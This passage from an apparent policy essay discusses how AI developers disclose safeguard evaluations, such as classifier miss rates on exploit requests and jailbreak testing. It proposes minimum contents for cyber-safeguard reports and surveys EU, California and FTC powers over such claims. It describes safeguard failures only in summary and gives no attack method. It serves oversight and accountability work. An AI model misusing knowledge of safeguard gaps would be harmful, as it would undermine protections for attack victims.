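Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions to METR's report removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it.

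Critics reply that this gives the public conclusions it cannot check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

Developers have much better reasons for redacting some facts than others. The wording of a working jailbreak would help attackers immediately, and details of how a lab speeds up its research would help its rivals. Reporting that a classifier missed 12 of 300 exploit requests would help neither group, because it doesn't show anyone how to get a request past the classifier or how to train a model. Some findings about safeguards would help attackers, such as the name of the one cloud platform where nobody reviews flagged accounts, but briefly delaying their publication is usually enough. Developers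 therefore have less excuse for redacting a report on cyber safeguards than one on their research methods.

A delay for repairs also needs a fixed end, or a developer could postpone a finding by never finishing the repair. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues allowed one month to fix emerging problems. That seems a reasonable starting point, with an extension only if the assessor agrees.

Canada's AI safety institute has taken a similar position, as summarised by AISI. It favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding sensitive details such as cyber test sets and jailbreaks. For a reader to judge a report on cyber safeguards, it should contain at least:

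- the exact claims tested and the failure rates that would have counted as too high
- the version record, the platform, the dates, and which safeguards were on
- who the testers were, how long they worked, who paid them, and what ties they have to the company
- the number of attempts, failures and wrongful blocks, with plain requests and determined attacks kept apart
- what access the testers asked for and did not get
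- what the developer removed, and whether the removal affects the conclusions
- which failures the developer has fixed, and whether anyone has retested them

Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will use AEF-1, a published standard for describing the conditions under which evaluators work. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than keeping them within management, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under review, and a regulator would be more independent.

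### What the law can compel

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a developer, request access to a model, including its source code, evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, and restrict or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

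The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale ones. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory must assess, and describes it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. An agent that can take over well-defended networks surely qualifies. It is less clear that the Commission could act over a filter that fails to stop petty criminals from using a model to break into small firms one at a time, unless the combined harm became large enough.

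The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have appropriate access but gives little detail about what counts as appropriate. A developer might offer ordinary API access when an evaluator wants logs, and both could say they are following the Code. The Commission could settle this by publishing the minimum access evaluators need to check each kind of claim.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, New York and California have both regulated frontier models, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters for a checker who relies on people inside the company. The state's Attorney General can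 seek up to $1 million for each violation.

But the California law is about catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Most of the intrusions Anthropic has disclosed would fall outside it, because people directed them or the damage was smaller.

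### When a restriction becomes a promise to customers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas do not show that either company broke the law.

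A usage policy that forbids using the model for hacking binds the customer but contains no claim about the filters. "Our safeguards block requests for exploits," by contrast, is a factual claim about the product. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

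Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the technique in the Amazon report is true but could easily become misleading. If a salesperson shortened it to "blocks 99% of attacks", a hospital choosing an AI supplier might rely on a claim that nobody had tested. An investigator would then compare the sales material with the test results the company held on the day the claim was made, so dated version records are useful as legal evidence as well as for testing.

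Deception law is poorly suited to protecting victims of intrusion, because the company whose network is attacked may never have bought the model or read about its safeguards. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It has used this power against companies with poor data security. Using it against a developer whose customer attacked someone else would extend it considerably, and the agency would have to show that the weak safeguard contributed to the harm.

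In most first-time deception cases, the FTC obtains an order governing the company's future conduct rather than a fine, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Such an order could require regular outside assessments, which would give a checker the authority that METR lacks at Anthropic.

A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If precise statements are more likely than vague ones to lead to subpoenas, it will probably remove miss rates from its next system card. Disclosure laws partly counter this incentive. California requires large developers to publish a framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. They therefore cannot stay silent, but the framework can still be vague about hacking.
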